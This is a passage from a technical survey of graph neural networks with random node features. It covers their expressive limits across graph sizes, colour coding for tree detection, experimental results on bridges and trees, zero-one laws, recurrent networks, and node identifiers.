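draws per graph. Here $\Omega(n/q^{10})$ means at least a constant times $n/q^{10}$ for large $n$. With two colours, this comes to about 5,800 draws at 200,000 nodes and $5 \times 10^{20}$ at a million.

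2-WL separates every one of these pairs, since it can count triangles. But for any uniformly Lipschitz network, a fixed number of colours is enough to approximate the mean output, and a fixed number of draws would then reveal any sizeable difference between two means. Large enough pairs cannot be told apart this way, so their means must be close. These networks therefore cannot approximate a function that is 1 on one graph of each pair and 0 on the other, which means they are not universal across sizes. This holds even for connected graphs with degrees of at most eight, and also for graphs of diameter two, which Nerem and colleagues get by adding one node adjacent to all others.

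Because the exponent is ten, this problem is unlikely to arise in practice. With ten colours, the bound requires no more than one draw until the graphs have over 200 billion nodes. Adding colours also takes much less computation than adding draws. One draw with $3n^2$ colours is enough for this pair, because all nodes then probably have different colours. For 200,000 nodes, this takes 37 random bits per node.

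### Random colours and higher Weisfeiler-Leman tests

Random colours can also succeed where $k$-WL fails. If $k$-WL cannot separate two $n$-node graphs, for some $k \geq 2$, it still cannot after a path of $\lceil \log_2(3n^2) \rceil$ new nodes is attached to each original node, because all the paths have the same length. But if all nodes are coloured 0 or 1 at random, the colours along each path give its original node a binary code. For $n = 100$ the codes have 15 bits, and the probability that at least two original nodes share a code is at most about 15%. A message-passing network can collect the codes and use them to recognise the graph, and it distinguishes the pair with probability above 2/3 from one random colouring of each graph.

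With a fixed number of colours and draws, random-colour networks and $k$-WL therefore each separate some pairs of graphs that the other cannot. However, the paths have to get longer as $n$ grows, and the network is specific to the pair, so this isn't an example of one network that works at every size. The comparison changes if the numbers of colours and draws aren't fixed, because enough colours make all nodes distinct.

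Nerem and colleagues also prove that, whatever the budget, a larger one can separate additional pairs of graphs. For every $s \geq 2$, some pair can be reliably separated with $s$ draws and two colours, but not with $s - 1$ draws. For every number of colours $q$ and number of draws $s$, some pair needs $q + 1$ colours when limited to $s$ draws.

### Colour coding for trees

Finding small trees inside a large graph is a useful task that one network can do at every size. Nerem and colleagues adapt colour coding, a method that Alon, Yuster and Zwick published in 1995. To check whether a tree with $k$ nodes occurs with its root at a given node:

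1. Give every node of the graph one of $k$ colours at random.
2. For a piece of the tree that consists of one node, each graph node records its own colour.
3. To join a child piece to its parent piece, each graph node combines a set of colours it has recorded for the parent piece with a set that a neighbour has recorded for the child piece. It may do so only if the two sets have no colour in common.
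4. After $k - 1$ joins, a node answers "yes" if it has recorded the set of all $k$ colours.

Because the sets must not overlap, the method never uses the same graph node twice, which anonymous message passing cannot rule out.

The method has no false positives. It misses an existing copy of the tree if two of its nodes share a colour. All $k$ differ with probability $k!/k^k$, so

$$\left\lceil \frac{k^k}{k!}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

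draws reduce the risk of a miss to at most $\alpha$. For a path on four nodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives 32 draws. C6 contains such a path and 2C3 does not, since its components have only three nodes, so 32 draws are enough to tell them apart.

The method does not use the size of the graph, but the number of draws and the length of the vectors grow quickly with the size of the tree. A ten-node tree needs 8,256 draws for the same $\alpha$. The vectors need an entry for each combination of tree node and set of colours, which means 64 entries for a four-node tree and 10,240 for a ten-node tree.

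A similar construction finds bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects their two ends. The network collects the colours within reach of each end without crossing the edge, and compares the two sets. For bridges that cut off fewer than some fixed number of nodes, the resources the network needs again don't depend on graph size, but the guarantee allows a small fraction of errors.

### Experiments on larger graphs

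Nerem and colleagues trained six-layer networks to find bridges whose smaller side has exactly four, five or six nodes, and to reject all other edges, including other bridges. They trained the networks on random graphs with 16 or 32 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 512. The networks used maximum aggregation and averaged their predictions over 16 draws. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive edges and the accuracy on negative edges, so constant inputs give exactly 50%. Precision is the share of edges marked positive that are positive.

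| Smaller side | Colours | Balanced accuracy, 32 nodes | Balanced accuracy, 512 nodes | Precision, 512 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 32 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 97.5% | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 32 | 94.3% | 93.6% | 13.5% |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes between 32 and 512 nodes, which is good evidence that the networks generalise across sizes on a local task. But the low precision shows that they often learned only part of the task. With 32 colours and a target of bridges with six nodes on the smaller side, the networks also marked 70% of the bridges with five nodes on that side and 93% of those with seven. Only about one edge in 75 is a true positive in this test, so these mistakes barely affect balanced accuracy.

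The rooted-tree experiment tested colours and draws but not larger sizes. All graphs had 24 nodes of degree 3, and the network had to decide whether a node is the root of a ten-node tree with three children and two leaves below each child. Half of the 16,000 test nodes were positive. Mean accuracy over five training runs was:

| Colours | 1 draw | 16 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
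| 8 | 62.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| 64 | 70.6% | 90.3% | 99.4% |

The best networks needed far fewer draws than the 8,256 in the guarantee. One reason is the larger palette, since ten nodes all get different colours in 48% of draws with 64 colours but in only 0.04% with ten. Training was not always reliable. With eight colours and 64 draws, three runs had error rates below 3%, while the other two had 15% and 26%.

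Nerem and colleagues repeated the triangle test by Sato and colleagues, training on graphs with 20 nodes of degree 3 and testing on graphs with 100. With continuous random values, the ROC-AUC on the larger graphs was 0.940. Rounding the inputs to two values, without retraining, lowered it only to 0.934. Both figures come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

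For some functions, a finite training set is provably enough for graphs of every size. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, an average over the nodes and a linear readout. It defines the distance between two graphs by how differently such a network represents their nodes' surroundings, under random inputs. By this measure, there is a finite set of graphs that includes one close to any given graph, whatever its size. If the target function changes little between nearby graphs, a network that fits it closely enough on this set, and isn't too sensitive to its input, is accurate on all graphs. The theorem assumes that training achieves the close fit, and the set may have to be very large. The condition on the target also rules out functions that distinguish one long cycle from two shorter ones, because the distance between those graphs is zero.

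### Zero-one laws on large random graphs

Many properties of random graphs become either almost certain or almost impossible as the graphs grow. If each edge is present with probability one half, almost every large graph contains a triangle. A property satisfies a zero-one law if its probability tends to 0 or to 1. Two groups independently proved by 1976 that every property expressible in first-order logic satisfies such a law. Having an even number of nodes doesn't satisfy one, because its probability alternates between 0 and 1 as nodes are added.

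*Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan, 2023) proved similar laws for networks that answer yes or no. In a GCN, each node roughly averages its neighbours' vectors. In a random graph with 5,000 nodes where each node has about 2,500 neighbours, if the random inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of this average is only about 0.006. All nodes therefore get almost the same vector, and the network gives the same answer on nearly all large graphs. The theorem assumes that the readout averages over the nodes and that the limiting vector isn't exactly on the border between "yes" and "no".

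This result holds whether the random features come with the data or from the network's own random initialisation. Adam-Day and colleagues consider randomly initialised node features in networks that sum over neighbours and over all nodes. They conclude that such a network, with fixed weights, cannot determine whether the number of nodes is even.

The law for sums assumes that the activation function is constant for very large and for very small inputs, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that certain weighted sums are not zero. One of these is a weighted sum of the mean random input, so this second assumption always fails if that mean is zero, as it is for all four distributions in the original EXP experiment. With two or more layers, it also fails for the function that the universality proof uses to cut values off at 0 and 1, because a vector of zeros then gives a sum of zero. The law for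 GCNs makes neither assumption.

Adam-Day and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If an invariant property satisfies a zero-one law for edge probability one half, then for every $\delta > 0$ a single network with random inputs gives the right answer with probability at least $1 - \delta$ on a random graph of any size. The network counts the nodes and uses the construction of Abboud and colleagues up to some threshold number. For larger graphs, it always gives the more common answer, so it can be wrong on every large graph with the less common answer. The result is therefore compatible with the failure of universality, which concerns the worst case.

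In experiments with untrained networks of one to three layers, GCNs settled on one answer by about 1,000 nodes. Networks that use sums needed larger graphs, in tests of up to 100,000 nodes. Adam-Day and colleagues also observed the effect on sparse random graphs, for which they have no proof. The effect depends on the type of graph. The three-layer network that separates copies of C6 from copies of 2C3 also works by averaging, yet its mean outputs for the two differ by 0.25 however many copies there are.

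### Networks that run longer on larger graphs

All these limits apply to networks with a fixed number of layers. Rosenbluth and Grohe let a network repeat one layer until it signals that it has finished, so it can take more steps on a larger graph. With random inputs, such a recurrent network can compute any computable function of a node that doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. The same network works on connected graphs of every size, and its answers are correct with high probability. It needs at most polynomially more time and memory than an ordinary algorithm for the same function.

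Without random inputs, these networks can compute exactly those computable functions that give the same output for any two nodes that colour refinement can't tell apart. Each node gathers a compact description of its final colour, uses it to build a graph containing a node of that colour, and runs the function's algorithm on that graph. Random identifiers make all nodes distinct, so the graph each node builds is the actual one.

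The result requires the following:

- The number of steps may grow with the graph.
- The numbers inside the network may have arbitrarily many digits. The proof stores whole strings of bits as fractions, so a tiny numerical difference can change the answer.
- The graph is connected, since nothing can reach a node from a separate component.
- Each node receives the number of nodes as an input, unless the network has a global readout and can count them itself.

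With more steps and unlimited precision, a single network can therefore be universal across graphs of every size, at least for computable functions on connected graphs. The theorem does not show that training would find the necessary weights. They amount to a hand-built computer, and small numerical errors could make it fail.

### Answers that hold for every set of identifiers

Random initialisation allows a network to be wrong on a few draws. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) considers a stricter requirement. One network must answer a yes-or-no question about a node on graphs of every size, and it must give the same answer whichever distinct real numbers the nodes receive as identifiers.

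Under this requirement, identifiers can be useless. If the functions inside the network are continuous and its output is always positive for "yes" and negative for "no", the network can answer only questions that some network without identifiers can also answer. This is true whether the network combines messages by taking their sum or their maximum.

The triangle and C6 show why. Suppose the nodes of the triangle have identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and those of C6 have 1, 2, 3, 1.001, 2.001 and 3.001, in order around the cycle. Every node of C6 then has almost the same surroundings as the matching node of the triangle. As the 0.001 difference shrinks, the outputs on matching nodes approach each other, because the network is continuous. If the output is positive on the triangle, it must also be positive on C6 for some assignment of identifiers, and therefore for all of them. The same holds for negative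 outputs, so the network cannot determine whether a node lies on a triangle.

A network that aggregates by maximum regains some power if nodes have identifiers and an output of exactly zero may count as "no". It can then test whether a node has at least two neighbours by subtracting the smallest identifier among them from the largest, which it can't do without identifiers. However, the positive outputs can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the test is fragile in practice.

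Discontinuous functions, such as a step from 0 to 1, help much more, because they can separate two values however close they are, such as 1 and 1.001. Soeteman and colleagues show that networks that aggregate by sum and use arbitrary functions can compute every node property that depends only on the node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. Networks that aggregate by maximum still cannot determine whether a node has an even number of neighbours, whatever functions they use.

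One trained network can also work on graphs of every size if a small probability of error is acceptable, even if it computes a continuous function. The networks of Sato and colleagues can detect triangles with high probability on graphs of every size if degrees are bounded. Each node then has only a few others near it in the graph, and their random values are rarely as close as 1 and 1.001.
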